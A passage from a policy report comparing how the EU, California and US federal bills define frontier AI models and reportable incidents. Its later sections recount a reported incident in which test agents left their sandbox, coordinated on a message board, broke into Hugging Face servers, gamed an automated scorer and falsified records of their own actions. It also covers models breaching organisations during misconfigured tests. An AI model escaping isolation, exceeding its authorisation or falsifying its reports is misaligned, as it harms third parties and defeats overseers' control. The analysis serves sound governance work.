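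When a firm fine-tunes another company's frontier model, California's statute does not clearly settle whether the original training run counts towards the firm's compute total. If it does, even the smallest fine-tune could make the firm a frontier developer, whereas hardly any would if only the firm's own compute counted.

### Efficiency, distillation and reasoning

Better data, model designs and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but estimates of the pace vary. The table shows how much compute a capability that first took 10^26 operations would need in later years if that amount fell by a factor of three or six each year.

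| Years later | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The training compute needed for the capability drops below the American threshold almost at once. It stays above the EU threshold for about two years at the slower pace and about fifteen months at the faster one. After that, a company could match a former frontier model without having to notify the Commission.

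Whether this is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission does not read the definition as a fixed level. On that view, a model that was once the most advanced can reasonably fall outside the definition later. The leading models have tended to stay above the threshold because, as Erben and colleagues observe, companies have usually used efficiency gains to train larger models.

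The American laws, however, aim to prevent catastrophes. Unless defences have improved, a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it takes 10^24 operations to train as when it took 10^26. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger should therefore fall over time. Legislators who also want to pick out the leading models will struggle to use the same threshold, because it would have to rise for that purpose.

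Distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, widens the gap because the Commission does not count the compute that trained the parent. Suppose the parent is the 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Using it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a new 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, including those, takes another 9 × 10^23. The new model's total is 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU threshold, though it may have acquired much of what made the parent valuable.

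The guidelines are less clear when a company distils its own model. The Commission generally treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so it might consider the smaller version covered along with the parent. The exclusion would apply more clearly to a competitor that distils the parent.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 raise a different difficulty, because part of their ability comes from compute used after training, when they work through many intermediate steps before answering. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token reply, and a hundred times as many to generate 100,000 tokens of reasoning. This extra compute can improve the answer considerably, but it does not count as training compute. The developer also cannot report it in advance, since users and deployers often choose how long the model reasons.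 The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason does count as training compute in both the EU and California.

A more capable model can use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, likely used less than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published neither figure. If two such models fell on either side of the 10^26 threshold, only the weaker one would count as a frontier model under SB 53. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the weaker model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report on the stronger one, because that duty applies only to frontier models.

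### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these problems, but reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for Governor Newsom, describe thresholds as "imperfect but necessary tools", and advise legislators to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. Erben and colleagues would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could examine properly. Testing every model for dangerous capabilities would cost far more and would produce results only after training.

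This defence works better for the EU than for the American states. In the EU, a developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so mistakes in either direction can be corrected. SB 53 provides for neither, so compute alone determines whether a model is frontier, although a revenue test then determines which developers owe most of the duties. Even in the EU, crossing the threshold triggers the systemic-risk duties at once, rather than just a closer look.

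Compute thresholds also need adjusting as models change. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, which update parts of a law without the full legislative process. The 10^23 and one-third figures are easier to change because they appear only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. California's 10^26 figure is written into a statute, SB 53, so only the legislature can amend it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

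None of these numbers appears to have changed yet. In an internal note seen by the news service MLex, the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the reliance on compute. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

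The European Commission has since appointed a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose models. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's discussions of evaluations and several kinds of risk on 23 November 2026. It does not mention the threshold, though the Commission could be reviewing it elsewhere.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU line to 10^26, with reviews twice a year. They argue that 10^25 captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators have enough staff to examine only a limited number well. Their study is independent advice, not the Commission's position. Raising the line would match the American figure and free the 400-billion-parameter model from the presumption. It would also leave more distilled and efficient models below the line, so the Commission would have to rely more on designating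 models individually.

One proposal is a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would keep the focus on the leading developers without a new decision each time the largest run grows. But the threshold would depend on figures that companies seldom publish, and one company's training run could change another's legal duties. A developer planning a run months ahead would have to guess what the threshold will be when the run finishes.

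## Defining a frontier model by capability, developer size or reach

Lawmakers who distrust a compute figure can look instead at what a model can do, how big its developer is, or how many people and organisations depend on it. The EU adds capability and reach to compute, while California and the FRONTIER Act add company size. Another bill before Congress contains no figure and would let the Commerce Department decide which models to cover.

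### Designating models by capability

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Training compute above the Act's threshold creates only a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

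In making that judgement, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its performance on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The Act does not specify how to weight these criteria, so a developer below the compute threshold cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

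The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill that Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would give Commerce a similar power. Within 180 days of enactment, the department would have to set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and designate those that meet them. It would give particular weight to whether a model is capable of behavior the bill makes reportable, such as evading human oversight. The words "or other" would let Commerce use a compute threshold instead, and it might well do so because it would have only 180 days to write the rules.

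The bill is partly circular. A company would have to report dangerous capabilities only after Commerce had designated it, but those reports are one of the main ways Commerce would learn which models are dangerous. If an obscure, undesignated developer's model suddenly became good at attacking computer networks, the developer would not have to report it, and officials would have to learn about the model from someone else.

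### The result depends on the test

Capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained. According to the recitals of the AI Act, which explain the Act's purpose, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after release, when a developer that has published the model's weights can no longer withdraw them.

Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, including how many attempts to allow at each task. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it will solve about 20% of the tasks with one attempt at each, 49% with three and 59% with four. The law would therefore cover the model if testers allowed four attempts but not if they allowed three, even though its weights would be the same.

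A model's measured capability also depends on how the test is set up. Testers can give the model more time to reason, connect it to hacking software, or let several copies divide up the work. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests may score close to zero on a hacking test until someone removes the refusals. For a law about catastrophic risk, the sensible test measures what a determined attacker could get the model to do, but this is also the most expensive test to run. Bommasani and colleagues said in 2025 that there was still no rigorous science of AI evaluation, so two competent teams could reach different answers about the same model.

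A capability threshold may also discourage developers from investigating or disclosing a model's dangerous properties, since those properties would trigger regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The public still depends on these companies for most of what it knows about their models. A government could require developers to test for dangerous properties, but it would first need some other threshold to decide which developers must run the tests.

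Supporters of capability tests think they are worth the effort because a compute threshold will cover too many harmless models. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, which would keep the category small. But frontier laws exist partly to find out which capabilities are dangerous, so a definition that requires knowing this already would work poorly at the start. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a capability trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous behaviour, if legislators drafted it cautiously.

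### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering the company instead of its models. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company's duties extend to everything it does that creates frontier risks, whichever model is involved.

They compare AI developers to banks because a developer keeps changing its models and the systems around them after release. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve one product at a time because a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

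Some risks also have little to do with any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method that the government could use to build powerful models. Or a developer might own a capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. Neither would be especially dangerous alone, but the combination could be. Dozens of small models working together raise the same problem, because each may fall below a compute threshold even if their combined abilities would justify oversight.

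A rule for companies also avoids having to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals and before any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires transparency reports for "new or substantially modified" models, in the words of Trahan's office. It gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write criteria for substantial modification.

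One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This answer is reasonable for American companies, whose accounts and owners a regulator can inspect, but less reassuring for a developer in a country that won't cooperate.

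They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. They reply that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks, so a law covering them would be necessary even if no longer sufficient. But they admit they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else.

Spending has the same weakness as compute, since it measures a company's inputs rather than the capability of its models. A spending threshold could cover a developer that spent $2 billion on a mediocre model but miss one that matched the frontier for $300 million. A 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, had already defended compute as the best tool for limiting the burden of regulation. A compute threshold can at least single out one model, whereas a company-wide rule may cover much more of a large firm's work.

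### Revenue and spending tiers

The American laws and bills mix the two approaches. Each starts with a model above 10^26 operations and then sorts the developers by size.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large frontier developer | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | No test | Published safety framework and fuller risk disclosure |
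| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency reports on deployed models; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

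The federal bill would reach much smaller businesses than California's heavier duties do. A developer with $30 million in annual revenue and $400 million in annual AI spending would total $90 million and $1.2 billion over 36 months, enough for the bill's large tier. To be a large frontier developer in California, it would have to increase its revenue more than sixteenfold. The federal test would also capture growth sooner, because it would be applied on the first day of every month to the preceding 36 months. A company whose revenue passed California's threshold in February would not count as large there until the following January.

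The bill's Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to substantial research and development spending would spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier. If it used its model only internally, its only duty would be to report critical safety incidents. It would not have to publish a transparency report, which is required only when a model is deployed to others, or report catastrophic risks from internal use, which is required only of the large tier.

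How a law defines spending determines how easily accountants can move a company below the spending threshold. Ball's own draft statute counts spending recognised under standard American accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act counts money paid or incurred for any kind of AI development, whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. The Act's definition is harder to avoid, and its breadth does little harm because the compute test already excludes companies that only build products such as film recommendation software.

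Both texts count affiliates' spending. Ball's text treats a 25% stake as control. The FRONTIER Act gives no percentage and mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that wording might exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but it would give a company an obvious way to split up its spending.

### Counting users and dependence

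Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The developer can rebut this presumption. If it stands, it settles one of the criteria for systemic risk, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue for using this power in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Their main concern is bias, such as a chatbot whose answers on a political question consistently lean slightly to one side. One such answer hardly matters, but millions could shift public opinion, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think harms from reach are almost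 certainly happening already, though they expect these to be less severe than harms from frontier capabilities.

The AI Act leaves room for dispute over whether reach alone is enough for a model to count as posing systemic risk. A recital says that a model should count if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. Since recitals guide the reading of a law but cannot override its text, the developer of an old but popular model could argue that the definition excludes the model. Röttger and colleagues consider a reach test legally feasible.

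Designating a model for its reach might also fail to reduce the harms that prompted the designation. Maldonado describes the EU's Code of Practice as narrowing systemic risk to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer designated because its popular model was biased might then spend most of its effort testing for dangers the model does not pose. A reach test makes more sense if it leads to duties that address the harms of wide use, such as testing for bias and paying close attention to complaints.

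The 10,000 figure is simple to apply for a developer with its own customer accounts, but it is a poor measure of how much people depend on a model. A software company might use one account to build a model into a till system for 40,000 shops, and the developer would count one business user. A model used by 10,000 copywriters would meet the presumption, but one used only by three electricity grid operators would not, even though a fault in it could do more damage. Röttger and colleagues leave critical infrastructure out of their study because it depends on where a model is used rather than on how many people use it.

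To apply a fuller test, a regulator would need several kinds of data:

- For chatbots and apps, monthly users of each model, with some way to avoid counting the same person twice.
- For API access, the number of business customers in the jurisdiction, how heavily they use the model, and roughly how many people use the products they build on it. Cloud companies would have to supply these figures for customers who buy access through them.
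- For critical infrastructure, the essential functions that rely on the model, and whether the operator could switch to another model or manage without one.

Röttger and colleagues propose that developers above a certain size report monthly user counts to the authority that enforces the Act. That would cover the first item and part of the second. Operators would have to supply the data on infrastructure, because the developer often cannot tell what a customer does with a model's answer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets a precedent by requiring financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers so that regulators can identify the critical ones.

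Users are hardest to count for open-weight models. A download may lead to no use or to a service with a million users, and people can share copies that the original site doesn't record. Röttger and colleagues consider surveys and public information as other sources, but neither gives a figure precise enough for a company to know whether it has crossed a legal threshold.

Reach may still be the most practical test for countries where no frontier developer is based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes governments that must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in its sample, which includes the EU, don't define general-purpose AI. A government with no frontier developer of its own may never see a developer's training records,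 but it can ask its banks and hospitals which models they depend on.

### Five hard cases

Five invented developers show how these tests differ:

- A laboratory with no revenue has spent $1.5 billion a year on AI for three years. It trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally.
- An open-weight developer in Asia spends $400 million a year. It trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and anyone can download the weights, including in Europe.
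- A start-up distilled a small model from a larger one, using 1.7 × 10^24 operations in total. The small model finds software vulnerabilities as well as the best models do.
- A company with $4 billion in yearly revenue spends $3 billion a year on AI and trains models above 10^26. It still sells an old one, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, to 50,000 European businesses.
- A software firm with $800 million in yearly revenue spends $30 million a year on AI. It lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model for 300 customers.

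| Test | No-revenue laboratory | Open-weight developer abroad | Small distilled model | Old, popular model | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute line | Not before an EU release | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU designation for capability | Not before an EU release | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| EU designation for reach | No | Hard to establish | No | Possible | No |
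| AI Incident Reporting Act | If designated | If designated | If designated | Unlikely | If the change crosses a threshold |
| SB 53 | Lighter duties | No | No | Company yes, old model no | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | No | No | Company yes, old model no | Unclear; lowest tier at most |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

No numerical test covers the distilled model. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones and spending more compute on each answer. An early version of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. This would have covered the start-up if its parent model qualified, but also a harmless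 distilled model that only summarised emails. According to Maldonado, New York removed the rule in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording.

The same amendments dropped a requirement that a frontier model's training compute cost more than $100 million. If an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, so the requirement would have made little difference at that price. At $1 an hour, the same training run would cost $56 million, and the requirement would have exempted the model from the law. As hardware improves, a cost floor exempts more models, even if they are as dangerous as those the law covered before.

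The law doesn't need to cover the old, popular model if it aims to prevent catastrophes, but leaving that model out is a serious omission if the aim is to find faults that affect millions of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach at least puts all of the company's models under one set of duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the safety framework has to apply only to the developer's frontier models, so the old one could be left out.

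SB 53 leaves it unclear whether compute from the original training run counts toward the fine-tuning firm's total. If it does, the firm's revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and it takes on the full set of duties for a trivial change. The FRONTIER Act's compute definition is unclear in the same way, but its spending test would keep the firm in the lowest tier. The AI Incident Reporting Act uses a better test, whether the modification causes the model to meet a threshold. As worded, though, the test applies to firms that modify a model Commerce has already designated, so it may miss a firm whose fine-tuning makes a previously ordinary model dangerous.

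However a frontier model is defined, oversight of foreign developers will be limited. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department investigate abroad where the law allows, but a designation would have little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

### Combining the tests

Lawmakers can require a developer to meet every test or make any one of them sufficient. Requiring every test keeps the category small. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, combined three conditions: more than 10^26 operations, either general ability or a design for fields such as biology and cyber operations, and availability to American users. The second condition included specialised models, but few of them need close to 10^26 operations, so the compute condition would have excluded most of them. The availability condition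 would also have excluded a model that its developer used only internally.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests setting one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, with any one of them enough for a model to qualify as frontier. This could include the distilled cyber model without lowering the general threshold for everyone. The EU system already works somewhat like this. The drawback is less certainty for developers and more work for officials.

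A better arrangement would apply the criteria in sequence, with compute and spending as a first filter to determine which developers must test their models and report the results. Officials could then use those results to decide which models need stricter safeguards. Because the law would require testing, a developer could not legally avoid the safeguards by skipping the tests. Separately, a model's reach could determine whether its developer has duties concerning widespread faults. This follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to choose each threshold to suit the policy's purpose. Officials would still need the power to designate models that fall below the first filter, like the start-up's, and would have to find those models themselves.

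The simplest improvement to the FRONTIER Act would be to drop the revenue condition from the large tier. The no-revenue laboratory would then need a safety framework and a yearly audit, while a start-up that had spent less than $1 billion would still be exempt.

Lawmakers will need to revise the numbers in whichever tests they choose. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that most characteristics vary continuously, so any line will be somewhat arbitrary. It adds that governments still manage with such lines in other fields. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years that considers gains in computing efficiency. Such gains are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the bill would allow the Under Secretary only to raise it.

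## What counts as a reportable incident

Laws that cover AI developers usually require them to report when something goes wrong. Much of what goes wrong with AI models is trivial, so the law has to define which events must be reported. Safety specialists in other industries distinguish four things that people treat as one in everyday speech. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, clean up its customer database.

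- A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Here, the agent has permission to delete records that it only needs to read.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The agent tries to delete every record, and an automatic check blocks the command.
- An incident is an event that causes harm. The agent deletes a week of orders, and customers don't get their goods.
- A serious incident causes harm above some legal threshold. The database belongs to a hospital, and a patient dies because the doctors cannot see a record of an allergy.

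Definitions differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, counts near misses as incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that sets policy standards, uses "AI incident" only for events that have done harm and "AI hazard" for those that plausibly could.

### The definitions side by side

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU, California and New York define narrower categories, such as "serious incident", but not "incident" itself. The table adds the two federal bills and METR's summary of the Code of Practice. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

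| Text | What counts | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | No |
| OECD, "AI incident" | An event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes |
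| EU AI Act, Article 3(49), "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights | Not for a breach |
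| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Any of four events | For three of the four |
| FRONTIER Act, "critical safety incident" | The same four events, with fewer conditions | For one of the four |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour of designated models, such as evading human oversight | No |

The OECD and the EU both include harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The EU's threshold is higher because most of the harms it covers must be serious.

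SB 53 lists these four critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside a test designed to elicit it.

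The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, repeats this list but omits the words about death and injury. A developer would therefore have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. Press and online summaries are right that only the catastrophic-risk trigger would require actual harm, though the deception trigger keeps its condition about increased risk.

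California's list of reportable incidents was once broader too. Legislators answered opponents partly by narrowing some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm," according to *SB 53* (September 2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state code, as published by CounselStack, still contains the injury conditions. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

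### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have each published an account.

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. The test gives an agent a piece of software and asks it to exploit a particular vulnerability to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model it never meant to release was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

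The problems had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked the internal service offline. The leaders who handled the outage did not know that agents had used the service as a message board, or understand why that mattered. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed some exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed.

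On 8 July the agents created a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Some continued after noting in their written reasoning that it was probably unauthorised.

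Accounts of the motive differ slightly. OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, but believed that the scorer would disqualify flags obtained that way. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

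Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the intrusion before OpenAI found it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made it public on 16 July. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. An OpenAI alert picked up unusual activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its part on 21 July.

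Nobody reported any injury. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for several internal services. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials, but it found no tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI found that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of the accounts, they only read data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

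The evidence is better for the attack than for the weeks before it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and saw more than a thousand transcripts. But they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say they noted every important redaction. The evidence for the events of May and June is OpenAI's own account, parts of which its staff had first presented at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, 2026).

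### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that the tests were misconfigured. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

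These breaches are harder to classify than OpenAI's. If a developer tells a model to attack a target and has mistakenly connected the test to the real world, the model may be doing what the developer asked. An outsider still suffers a break-in, but the developer has less clearly lost control of the model. A definition based on harm to the victim would treat the two companies' breaches alike, while one based on control might cover only OpenAI's.

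### Five cases

The table below compares the Hugging Face breach with four invented cases:

- A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody has yet used the copy.
- A person dies after months of heavy chatbot use, and the family blames the conversations.
- A model under test tries to reach the internet, and a monitor shuts it down before it succeeds.
- Criminals exploit one flaw in a model to cheat 5,000 people out of $400 each, or $2 million in total.

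It assumes that the law in question covers every model and developer, and does not address whether EU law covers models still in testing. It applies only one of the AI Incident Reporting Act's triggers, the one for evading human oversight.

| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Stolen weights | Death after chatbot use | Escape stopped in time | 5,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Probably | Yes | If harm was near | Yes |
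| OECD incident | Yes | Unclear | If the chats contributed | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Unclear | If the chats contributed | No | If losses are added up |
| Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | If the chats contributed | No | If losses are added up |
| SB 53 | Unclear | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | No | No | Possibly | No |

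California's loss-of-control trigger covers only incidents "causing death or bodily injury," which excludes the Hugging Face breach and leaves only the deception trigger. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. The deception trigger has an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but it should not apply here because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. However, in the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned only about fooling the automated scorer, not people, so OpenAI could deny that the agents meant to subvert its monitoring. The statute also requires the deception itself to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the agents did not get into Hugging Face by falsifying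 records.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this argument because its only criterion is whether there was a "loss of control", but it does not define the phrase. Agents that leave a test and attack another company for several days are out of control in the ordinary sense. A developer might reply that it could have switched them off at any time, and that control is lost only when the off switch stops working. The breach would not be reportable on that reading, which can hardly be what the sponsors want, and they could settle the question by adding a one-line definition.

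In Europe, the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, while the Act covers only incidents that involve one of its listed harms. To bring the Hugging Face breach under the Act, a lawyer would have to argue that the damage to the company's systems was serious harm to property, or that the access to private data broke a law protecting fundamental rights. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The difference between the Code and the Act matters most for a developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, because it could rely on the Act's shorter list.

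California's injury condition is hardest to defend when model weights are stolen. A developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was injured, by which time the thief might have made many copies. The developer might also never learn that a particular injury involved its stolen model. The FRONTIER Act and the Code make the theft itself reportable. Under the AI Act, reporting depends on whether copying a file does "serious harm to property" when the owner still has the original. The OECD's list includes breaches of intellectual property rights, but only those resulting from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and someone who copies a model has not necessarily used it. The AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be implicated.

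A death allegedly linked to conversations with a chatbot is not reportable under the American laws, although the EU puts death near the top of its list. Three of the American triggers are stolen weights, a developer losing control of its model, and a model deceiving its developer, none of which happened in this case. The remaining trigger requires a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU and the OECD have no such minimum, but someone must show that the conversations contributed to the death at least indirectly, which may take a court years. The AI Incident Database can list the case at once because it accepts allegations.

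The definitions that require harm do not cover a **stopped escape**. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could reasonably say it kept control because its monitor worked. The deception trigger in both American texts might apply if the model had disguised what it was doing, but only if the attempt also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The frauds meet the OECD's definition, which covers any harm to property, however small. The AI Act requires serious harm, and a loss of $400 is not serious for most people, though a loss of $2 million might be. The American laws would exclude the frauds even if the losses were 500 times larger, because they count theft towards catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here criminals are directing the model.

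The state laws and the FRONTIER Act therefore cover signs of a catastrophe, while the European texts cover almost any kind of harm to people. A developer with customers in both the US and the EU could have to report the chatbot death only to EU authorities. If the federal bill passed in its July form, the developer could have to report a harmless loss of control only to US federal authorities.

### Whether to include near misses

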